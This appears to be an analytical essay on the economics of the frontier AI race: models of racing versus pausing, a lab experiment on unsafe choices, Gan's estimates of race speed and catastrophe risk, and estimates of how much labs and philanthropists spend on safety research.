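In the first row, a state that considers a catastrophe five times as bad as winning is good would pause if it trusted its rival and race if it did not. It would have to consider a catastrophe almost nine times as bad to pause without that trust. Both thresholds for pausing, with and without trust, fall sharply when racing is less likely to decide the outcome.

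Inequality between the states can break this symmetry. Suppose the leader's advantage is a third larger than the boost a state gets from racing, and the other figures are as in the first row. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. The laggard then has a 38% chance of winning, which it would not have had if both had paused.

A pause in the model differs considerably from an ordinary moratorium, because a state that pauses can still win the race, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. An indefinite halt would give neither state the prize, so a state would have to fear catastrophe more than these thresholds suggest before it accepted such a halt. Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that fear of uncontrolled AI has grown since 2023, but these do not show how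 governments weigh that fear against losing to a rival.

### A laboratory race

The models predict what rational players would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a similar game.

They took the game from evolutionary models, in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled developers who can work safely or gain speed by ignoring precautions. A careless developer moves *s* times as fast as a careful one but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. When the prize is large and close, the model gives two thresholds:

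- Everyone is better off if all are careful when *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.
- Carefulness spreads by imitation only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). A careless developer always beats a careful one and shares the prize with another careless one, so it does better than a careful one unless setbacks are very common.

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, players end up careless even though they would all prefer everyone to be careful. When the prize is far off, the smaller rewards along the way matter more, and players who start safely and then copy their opponent's last move can limit carelessness.

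Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps and also earned more in that round. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it equally.

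Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and those who did lost everything they had earned in the race. A player's risk of a setback was the share of their choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 units if the maximum risk was 10%, but 27 if it was 60% and only 7 if it was 90%.

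Participants responded little to these differences. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later, after seeing that the first participants did not behave as their model had predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate difference that is not statistically significant in regressions that control for participants' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

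Part of the explanation may be that the game rewards a single Unsafe choice. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, one Unsafe round out of nine wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that round adds only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. A player who wants to win therefore needs to be only slightly less safe than the opponent, and the opponent has the same incentive.

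The clearest pattern was that people copied each other. The odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one, depending on the regression. But some of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two reckless players will appear to copy each other. The analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance gives each pair its own baseline. In that analysis, when participants had just played Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe were only 1.3 times as high if the opponent had played Unsafe, and this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

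The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both participants had played Safe, each step a participant was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one regression (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out the participant's first choice (*p* = 0.11). After a participant's own Unsafe choice, being further behind was estimated to lower the odds of choosing Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

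Even if the result were confirmed, it would be weak evidence of how often AI companies cut corners. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people less safe than they would have been alone. The participants were strangers playing for a few pounds, with no staff, regulators or reputation to consider. Most importantly, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm may hold back because its rival's carelessness could destroy it too. Participants in the experiment had no such reason to hold back.

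## How much faster a race goes than a common rule would allow

In a race, a careless developer endangers its rivals as well as itself, but it has little reason to count the harm to them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how much faster this makes labs go than they would under a common rule, a limit on development that binds every developer at once. In his main scenario, three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule most profitable for them, the same three labs would finish in 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

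Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Futures Project offers them as example numbers and says it is "highly uncertain" about how fast AI will progress and how hard alignment is. Gan's results show what follows if those numbers are right.

### Computing power, safety knowledge and hazard

The model covers the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates AI engineering and AI that surpasses top experts in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, in shares of 50%, 5% and 45% at full speed. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the speed of that research, and by the end of the period better AI has made the same computing power ten times as productive.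 Progress therefore accelerates, with the first half of the capability scale taking about 15 months and the second half about three.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects all later systems as well as current ones. The hazard at any moment is

(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of using systems of the current capability, and *k* is the danger of moving on to stronger systems whose properties nobody knows yet. In the scenario, each contributes half of the total risk. At a 5% safety share, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, which halves the hazard of any given system every eight months.

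A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it is also exposed to that level's dangers for longer. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard for each month a lab delays its arrival. At full speed, a month of delay removes about 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard through extra knowledge and adds about 2.6 through longer exposure, so *V* is roughly 8.3 percentage points. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard. A probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.386, and lowering *H* by 0.083 reduces the probability to about 73%.

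*V* gets smaller as labs slow down, because less danger remains for the next month of delay to remove. So a lab that is willing to slow down at all has to decide how small *V* must be before the lab slows no further.

### Two stopping rules

Each lab wants to maximise

e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + Π*p*),

which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by a discount for arriving at month *T*, multiplied by what the lab is then worth. *B* is its value without the prize for commercial leadership, Π is the prize, and *p* is its chance of winning it. A catastrophe caused by any lab leaves all of them with nothing. The discount rate *r* is 0.25% a month, or 3% a year.

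Under a common rule all the labs slow down together, so nobody's chance of winning changes. Another month of delay improves the labs' prospects by *V* and costs them *r*. The rule that is best for them slows development until

*V* = *r*.

When one of *N* equal labs slows down alone, it lowers the total hazard by only *V*/*N*, because its own systems cause only one *N*th of that hazard. The other labs gain just as much from the delay, but the lab ignores their gain. The hazard externality is the part of the added risk from a lab's speed that falls on others.

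The lab also becomes less likely to win the prize. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. He sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5, and a lab one year ahead of both its rivals wins 55% of the time.

Suppose that *B* is 100 and Π is 300. Each of three level labs then expects 100 plus a third of 300, or 200. Arriving a month later than the others lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it 5, or 2.5% of its value. In general this loss is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half in this example). The lab stops slowing when *V*/*N* equals this loss plus *r*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

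*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the 0.25% threshold under the common rule. If a month of delay removed 4 percentage points of hazard, labs that delayed together would gain 16 times what they lost. But a lab acting alone would gain 1.3% and lose 2.75%, so it would not delay.

### What the race costs

The table gives the results for three labs. In the second row, each lab counts all the harm from its own research but still competes for the prize. In the third row, the labs ignore each other's losses, but speed has no effect on who wins.

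| Case | Labs stop slowing when *V* is | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Labs can finish with only 0.06% of their computing power because the total keeps doubling. By month 69 the total has grown almost 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than three times as much computing power as half the total was at the start. The labs also have almost four times as long to learn about safety as they do in the race, which makes the final system about 80 times less hazardous. If chip production could not keep growing at this rate for nearly six years, labs would take much longer to finish with the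 same research share.

The labs would choose the 69 months together for profit, without caring about anybody else's survival. The length depends on their patience. If they discounted the future at 9% a year instead of 3%, the common rule would stop at a *V* of 0.75%, as the race does without the contest, and they would finish in 55 months with a 12% risk.

The contest's share of the gap between the race and the common rule depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If Gan removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39%. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm from its speed needs a third as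 much private gain to justify going faster, and most of its private gain comes from the contest.

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is a forecasting group's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The race again takes 18 months, but the common rule now allows 0.72% of computing power for capability research, takes about four years and leaves a risk of 3.8%. A racing lab stops slowing at a *V* of 1.7%, which is 6.9 times the common rule's level, down from 33 times in the earlier exercise. Removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done before removing the hazard externality and 20% if done after, an average of 44%, so the hazard externality now accounts for more of the gap.

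That shift comes partly from Gan's method. He adjusts κ each time so that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research. When a month of delay removes less danger, a smaller advantage from being ahead is enough to produce the same split. The formula puts κ at about 0.01 in the 25% case, so a year's head start improves a lab's odds by only 12%. If he had kept the original κ, the labs would have put everything except their 5% safety share into capability research.

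The number of labs also affects the race's speed and risk. With the 75% scenario's other figures unchanged, two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% risk. Four or five labs put in 95%, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% risk. Each new lab adds competition for the prize and lowers the share of the total hazard that each lab's own research causes. Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same as labs join. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may do less capability research, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

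### Larger safety budgets in a race

A government could require labs to devote more of their computing power to safety without limiting their speed. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk in a race from 75% to 53.6%. Labs learn only about 62% faster with five times the computing power for safety, because at a 5% share half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share.

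If capability research stayed at 50%, a 25% safety share would still lower the risk to about 46%. But with more safety knowledge, a month of delay removes less risk, so *V* drops below 8.3% and the labs speed up. They raise capability research to 75%, which leaves no computing power for customers and cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. Under a common rule, the same 25% safety share gives a risk of 4.1%.

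Better safety research has a similar effect. If it becomes 25% more productive, the risk at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs then raise capability research from 50% to 61%, which brings the risk back up to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. This problem is milder than in the models of pacing, where making a technology less dangerous could start a race between two firms. Here the labs are already racing, and extra safety work still helps them.

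The model cannot show whether competition makes labs spend too little on safety, because Gan fixes the share of computing power each lab uses for it. If the labs could choose this share, they would move computing power from customers to safety, since serving customers earns them nothing in the model. A real company that depends on revenue might do the opposite.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a single lab whose regulator can control speed and safety together. The regulator lets customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period. If all the extra computing power comes from customers at a constant rate, the safety share rises from 5% to 14.8%, the risk falls to 57.7%, and the lab finishes on the same date as before. This is most of the risk reduction that a 25% safety share achieves in the race.

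The lab can do better by using the extra computing power early. The best schedule Gan finds starts with more than a third of all computing power on safety and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale. It lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the less dangerous scenario. Acting early helps because the knowledge gained protects every later system. The lab also gives up less by devoting a large share to safety at the start, when it has fewer chips and its models are less useful to customers. But the benefit is this large only because Gan assumes that safety learning depends on the share of computing power and not on the number of chips. If more chips also meant faster learning, waiting would be more attractive.

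Extra computing power for safety could also come from capability research. In this calibration, that reduces the hazard by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that research frees when the takeoff period ends. If customers' share of computing power would rise above 63.5% after that period, the extra computing power for safety should come only from customers. If their share would be lower, some should also come from capability research. If the regulator is willing to let customers lose about 30% of their services, capability research should contribute even if customers could use all the computing power it later frees.

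The answer also depends on how much capability research a lab does now. If that research takes more than 64% of the lab's computing, a small cut causes so little delay that research is always the better place to take computing from. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's stock-market filing implies that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Some of that served free users, so the research share could still be below 64%, but the figure suggests that Anthropic should slow capability research to free computing for safety work, and that the 50% research share in the race model may be too low for Anthropic.

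### Slowing down alone, and publishing everything

One lab could slow down without waiting for a common rule. The table shows what happens in the 75% scenario if one of the three labs cuts its research share and the other two respond.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share of its rivals | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three use the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
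| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one lab nearly stops, risk falls by 27% of the amount it would fall under the common rule. The rivals slow down a little because each now has almost an even chance of winning, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe and slightly less to gain from another month's head start. If the prize were smaller, they could instead speed up in response to a modest cut.

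The 27% understates how much one lab's restraint helps. A lab acting alone lowers the risk by 18 percentage points and achieves about 41% of the common rule's reduction in cumulative hazard. The figure for the probability of catastrophe is only 27% because a high probability falls slowly at first as the hazard falls. But the lab's chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1%. A promise by all three labs to use the common rule's share would also break down without enforcement, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

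Requiring every lab to publish its capability findings immediately could remove the incentive to race without limiting their speed. All labs would always have the same technology, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also bring superintelligence sooner for the whole industry, and the lab would weigh that gain against the added hazard in the same proportion as the industry does. Gan shows that the labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

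This works only if publication is complete and immediate. If findings come out three months late, their discoverer has a three-month head start, and developers are partly competing again. Secret research has the same effect. Publication would also help foreign rivals outside the arrangement, which is a serious problem for a country that values its lead.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 50% research share in the race is an assumption, like the 75% risk. Gan chooses the share first, then finds the κ that makes racing labs pick it. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a given speed, not whether real labs face such a contest. Only the product of κ and π affects the speed, so the model also cannot be used to distinguish a large prize from a decisive head start.

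The inference also assumes that labs believe in the danger. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, *V* at a 50% research share is less than 0.75% a month. Discounting and the hazard externality would then make labs race past 50% even without a contest, so no value of κ fits. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the model's figure. Still, lab leaders who thought the risk was 10% could race this fast even if being first brought them no special prize. A better understanding of the risk might slow them more than a smaller prize would.

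If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, each month is so dangerous that staying longer at a given level of capability adds a lot of risk. With a nine-month takeoff, *V* is highest when the research share is 16% and falls beyond that. A lab whose rivals choose 50% would then do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible than by matching them, so 50% cannot be an equilibrium. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, the labs put 95% of their computing power into capability research, finish in seven months and face a 77% risk.

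This limit matters because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the length of the takeoff range from nine to 18 months. Its forecasts are also changing quickly. Six days after Gan posted his paper, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. An earlier arrival would not necessarily shorten the takeoff, but it would give labs less time to prepare for it.

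The rate at which safety research reduces hazard is another guess. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, says that nobody has measured it and infers it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a good regulatory regime could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. He treats that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. If safety research is three quarters as productive as he infers, the risk in the race rises to 89%. If it is half as productive, he finds no equilibrium in which all the labs choose the same speed.

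The same uncertainty affects plans to cap the hazard directly. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the hazard near 1% a month and allows a delay of no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the 1% limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them about 17. The regulator has 30 months in all, but capability research needs some of the computing power. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

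Some results hold up better than the exact figures. With a full-speed takeoff of 36 months, the common rule takes 84 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 4%. In the other cases Gan tests above the 12% limit, the race still carries much more risk than the common rule. The share of that difference that comes from the contest varies more. When the full-speed risk is 15%, removing the contest first closes less than half of the gap.

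### A rival outside the rule

A 69-month takeoff is possible only if every serious competitor follows the rule. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a country that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. A common rule that can delay the three labs by no more than 12 months lowers the risk from 75% to 47% at best. If the country had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up with a halted leader in 4.4 months.

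The two countries could agree to pause together, but the agreement would get harder to maintain over time. Both would keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed research could advance faster than at the start. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause, but less than six after two years. The leader would then have less time to discover a violation and respond, so it would have to spend more on inspections.

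After about 19 months, the necessary inspections cost more than a country gains from the agreement. If both countries also do verified safety research during the pause, the agreement can last for about 25 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs, but even the longest agreement would last only about half as long as the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The growing stock of chips shortens the warning time, so a deal that limited new chips as well as research could last longer.

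## Whether safety research is underfunded

Gan's model leaves open how much racing labs would choose to spend on safety research, but economists have a standard reason to expect too little. Knowledge of how to make AI safe is largely a public good, so people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. If one lab publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, its rivals can use the method too, and everyone is a little less likely to suffer a catastrophe.

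### Paying for a share of the benefit

Suppose three labs can all use any safety research that one of them does. If they spend *S* million dollars in total, they avoid expected losses of 60√*S* million dollars, and each lab gets a third of that benefit. Because of the square root, they must spend four times as much to double the benefit.

If the labs decided together, they would keep spending until another dollar of research saved them only a dollar. An extra dollar saves 30/√*S* dollars, so they would stop at $900 million. A lab deciding alone counts only its own third of the saving, 10/√*S* dollars, and has no reason to add anything once the total reaches $100 million. The labs therefore fund one ninth of the amount that would be best for them jointly. In general, if the benefit is *B*√*S* and each of *N* labs gets 1/*N* of it, the best joint amount is *B*²/4 and the labs fund 1/*N*² of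 that, or *B*²/(4*N*²), so five labs would fund 4% of the best amount.

The fraction depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the benefit grew with the fourth root of spending instead of the square root, three labs would fund 23% of the best joint amount.

In this simple model, total spending stays at $100 million whoever pays. If one conscientious lab spends the full $100 million, the other two will spend nothing, and if a charity gives $50 million, the labs will cut their own spending by the same amount. Small contributions only replace money that somebody else would have spent.

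The labs' own losses are also only part of what society would lose. If the labs together would bear a tenth of the total harm, the best amount for society is $90 billion, 100 times the best amount for the labs and 900 times what they spend. A different benefit curve would change the multiples, but the two gaps would still compound, because each lab ignores its rivals' losses and all of them ignore most of the public's.

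Real safety research has some of the features that cause this problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes underfunding to high upfront costs and to benefits that spill over to other companies. AI companies also share a reputation. After an accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public might turn against all of them, including those that had paid for better precautions.

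### What a lab gains from its own research

The example leaves out any private reward for doing safety research, and there are several. One is a better product, since a model that ignores instructions or invents facts is both less safe and harder to sell. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to align AI, and it became a standard way to make chatbots useful.

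Suppose that every dollar a lab spends on safety also wins it 50 cents of profit from its rivals' customers. The research then costs the lab only 50 cents on the dollar, and the three labs spend $400 million in total instead of $100 million. If the reward is 67 cents, they spend $900 million, the amount that is best for them together, and if it is higher, they spend more than that. Competition for customers can therefore cancel out the free-riding among labs. It is harder for competition to make up for the harm to everybody else, because the labs would spend the $90 billion that is best for society only if the reward were almost 97 cents.

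Commercial value helps some safety research get funded, but it can also keep other labs from using the results. A lab has good reason to publish a method that only prevents catastrophes, since a rival's catastrophe would hurt it too, but less reason to publish one that also gives it the best product.

A second reward is recruitment. Amodei founded Anthropic partly on the theory that a careful company could start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to avoid losing staff or customers. He writes that many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

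When one lab spends more on safety, this mechanism leads its rivals to spend more too, whereas in the simple model they free-ride and spend less. Staff plausibly have this much influence because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about the technology. Askell and colleagues also point out that people in companies care how their products affect the world, so treating companies as pure profit-seekers is a worst case.

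But Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he does not say how much money his rivals went on to spend. He also acknowledges that a company has more influence over the others when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Outside evidence is less encouraging. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reported in July 2026 that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. The institute ranked Anthropic first with a C+ and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. In December, EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) described a letter in which Shaya Zarkesh told former colleagues that Anthropic's example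 may have little effect on labs that do not trust or talk to it.

Both accounts could be right. A low-cost practice that job candidates notice may spread quickly among companies while they quietly drop promises that would slow them down. Neither the institute's grades nor Zarkesh's letter measures spending, so both are only indirect evidence about research budgets.

### The research that private rewards miss

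Customers reward safety when they can see it and when they are the ones who would get hurt. Askell and colleagues cite a brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018. Drivers will pay for good brakes to protect themselves, but faulty brakes also endanger pedestrians, who have no say in which car the driver buys. Likewise, a company that buys an AI system will pay for one that doesn't delete its files. It has much less reason to pay for research that stops the system from helping somebody else build a weapon.

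A lab also has to know about a danger before it can respond to demand for safety. Askell and colleagues note that companies with inaccurate information about their own products will invest less in safety than their customers want. This applies especially to misalignment that appears only in more capable models, since neither the lab nor its customers have seen it yet.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* likewise finds that market forces do much less to prevent catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders than accidents that mostly hurt the buyer. Lawsuits only partly make up for this, because once the damages would bankrupt a company, a disaster ten times as large costs it no more.

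Insurance could extend these motives a little. An insurer that covered every major lab would pay for an accident caused by any of them, so it would gain from research that made them all safer. Insurers in other industries have funded safety research. The paper favours a single specialised insurer, ideally one the labs own jointly, but says this is unlikely unless governments require it. Even then, no insurer could pay a claim for human extinction, so premiums could not reflect that risk.

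Companies therefore have the strongest commercial incentive to make present models reliable, and a weaker one to prevent their misuse. The research that matters most in a race to superintelligence is aligning systems more capable than people and checking whether the alignment worked, but companies have the least incentive to fund it because it may bring no sales for years.

### How many people, and how much computing power

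The most widely quoted figure on safety staffing comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had around 200 of them, while earlier reports had put xAI's team at two or three.

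The count is rough. As Mentat points out, it doesn't define a safety role, and Olson's method is not public. The 11,000 employees also include people in sales, law and administration. If only half of them do technical work, safety's share of the technical staff is nearly 7%.

The definition of safety can change the result even more. A lab with 1,000 technical staff might have 30 studying how to align systems more capable than people, 50 testing models for dangerous abilities, 70 building safeguards against misuse and 150 training models to follow instructions. Depending on which groups it counted, the lab could truthfully report a safety share of 3%, 8%, 15% or 30%. If safety research means work whose main effect is to lower the chance of serious harm, most of the last group should not count.

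In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how they divide their computing power, which the company called one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

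Research uses only part of a lab's computing. If research took the 73% of Anthropic's computing spending that did not go to serving paying customers, safety's 6% share of research computing was a little over 4% of the total, close to the 5% that Gan assumes. But the 6% comes from one week in July, which may not have been typical, because a large training run can lower safety's share without any cut in safety work.

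The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic also cautioned that this share does not show the company's total effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. This caveat is reasonable, since a researcher who designs a test for deception may use a few chips for a week, while a single training run occupies a data centre for months. But a lab could also be using little computing power for safety because its safety researchers cannot get more.

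Outsiders would need a common definition before they could compare labs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to get one. Each company would log every job its chips run, and auditors would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to show whether a lab had cut capability research from two thirds of its computing power to a fifth, as in their example, but it might not be accurate enough to show whether safety had 3% or 6%.

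The table compares the measured shares with two well-known targets: OpenAI's 2023 pledge and a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

| Measure | Share for safety |
|---|---|
| Staff of four leading labs, March 2026 | 3.4% |
| Anthropic's research computing, one week in July 2026 | 6% |
| All of Anthropic's computing, same week (rough estimate) | 4% |
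| OpenAI's 2023 pledge, as a share of the computing power it had secured by then | 20% |
| Bengio and colleagues' target for research budgets | At least 33% |

### What became of OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to align superintelligence, and it created a "Superalignment" team to do the work. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

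The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power rather than a share of whatever OpenAI bought later. OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling every year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its computing power has grown at the same rate since 2023, 20% of the 2023 amount is less than 1% of the 2026 amount. A lab could keep such a pledge in full while spending a shrinking share of its resources on safety.

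### How much money, and which way it is moving

Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If 73% of that was for research and 6% of the research spending was for safety, then Anthropic spent about $440 million on computing for safety that quarter, a rate of about $1.75 billion a year. This estimate is rough because it applies one week's share to a whole quarter and counts free users' computing as research. It also leaves out salaries.

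Philanthropic grants are the best-documented source of funding outside the labs. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists about $400 million of grants for 2025 from its funds for AI and for global catastrophic risks, and may give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, says it has made $130 million in grants. The main funders' totals add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The second figure is partly a forecast, and both count some money twice because funders often give through one another.

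Not all of this money pays for alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation's AI grants also cover biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and other funders support policy work and training. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, but government spending is harder to add up because much of it reaches researchers through general science grants that do not separate alignment from the reliability of ordinary software.

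If the estimate for Anthropic is about right, the company alone spends about as much on computing for safety as philanthropists expect to give in safety grants in 2026. Grants alone would therefore greatly understate the field's funding, but including everything a lab calls safety may overstate how much goes to problems that private incentives neglect.

The trend in safety spending is clearer than its level. Safety spending is growing very fast, but capability spending is growing at least as fast. Safety grants may more than triple between 2025 and 2026, while Anthropic's computing bill has been quadrupling each year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $40 billion a year at the latest quarter's rate. If safety spending starts at 6% of capability spending and triples every year while capability spending quadruples, then after three years safety spending will be 27 times as large but only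 2.5% of capability spending.

Whether that counts as progress depends on whether safety research has a fixed problem to solve. If it does, a 27-fold increase is very good news, even with a falling ratio. If instead each new generation of models brings new problems in proportion to the money spent on it, the ratio matters more and safety research is falling behind.

### How much society should spend

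In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much of its income a country should give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone, even if its people care only about their own lives. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output to limit a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

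If *s* is the share of income that a country spends on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones assumes a cautious value of 0.01 for effectiveness and a risk of 1%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules, which is about 180 times what an average person consumes in a year. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

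His full model allows for diminishing returns and assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period if nothing is spent. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

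| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

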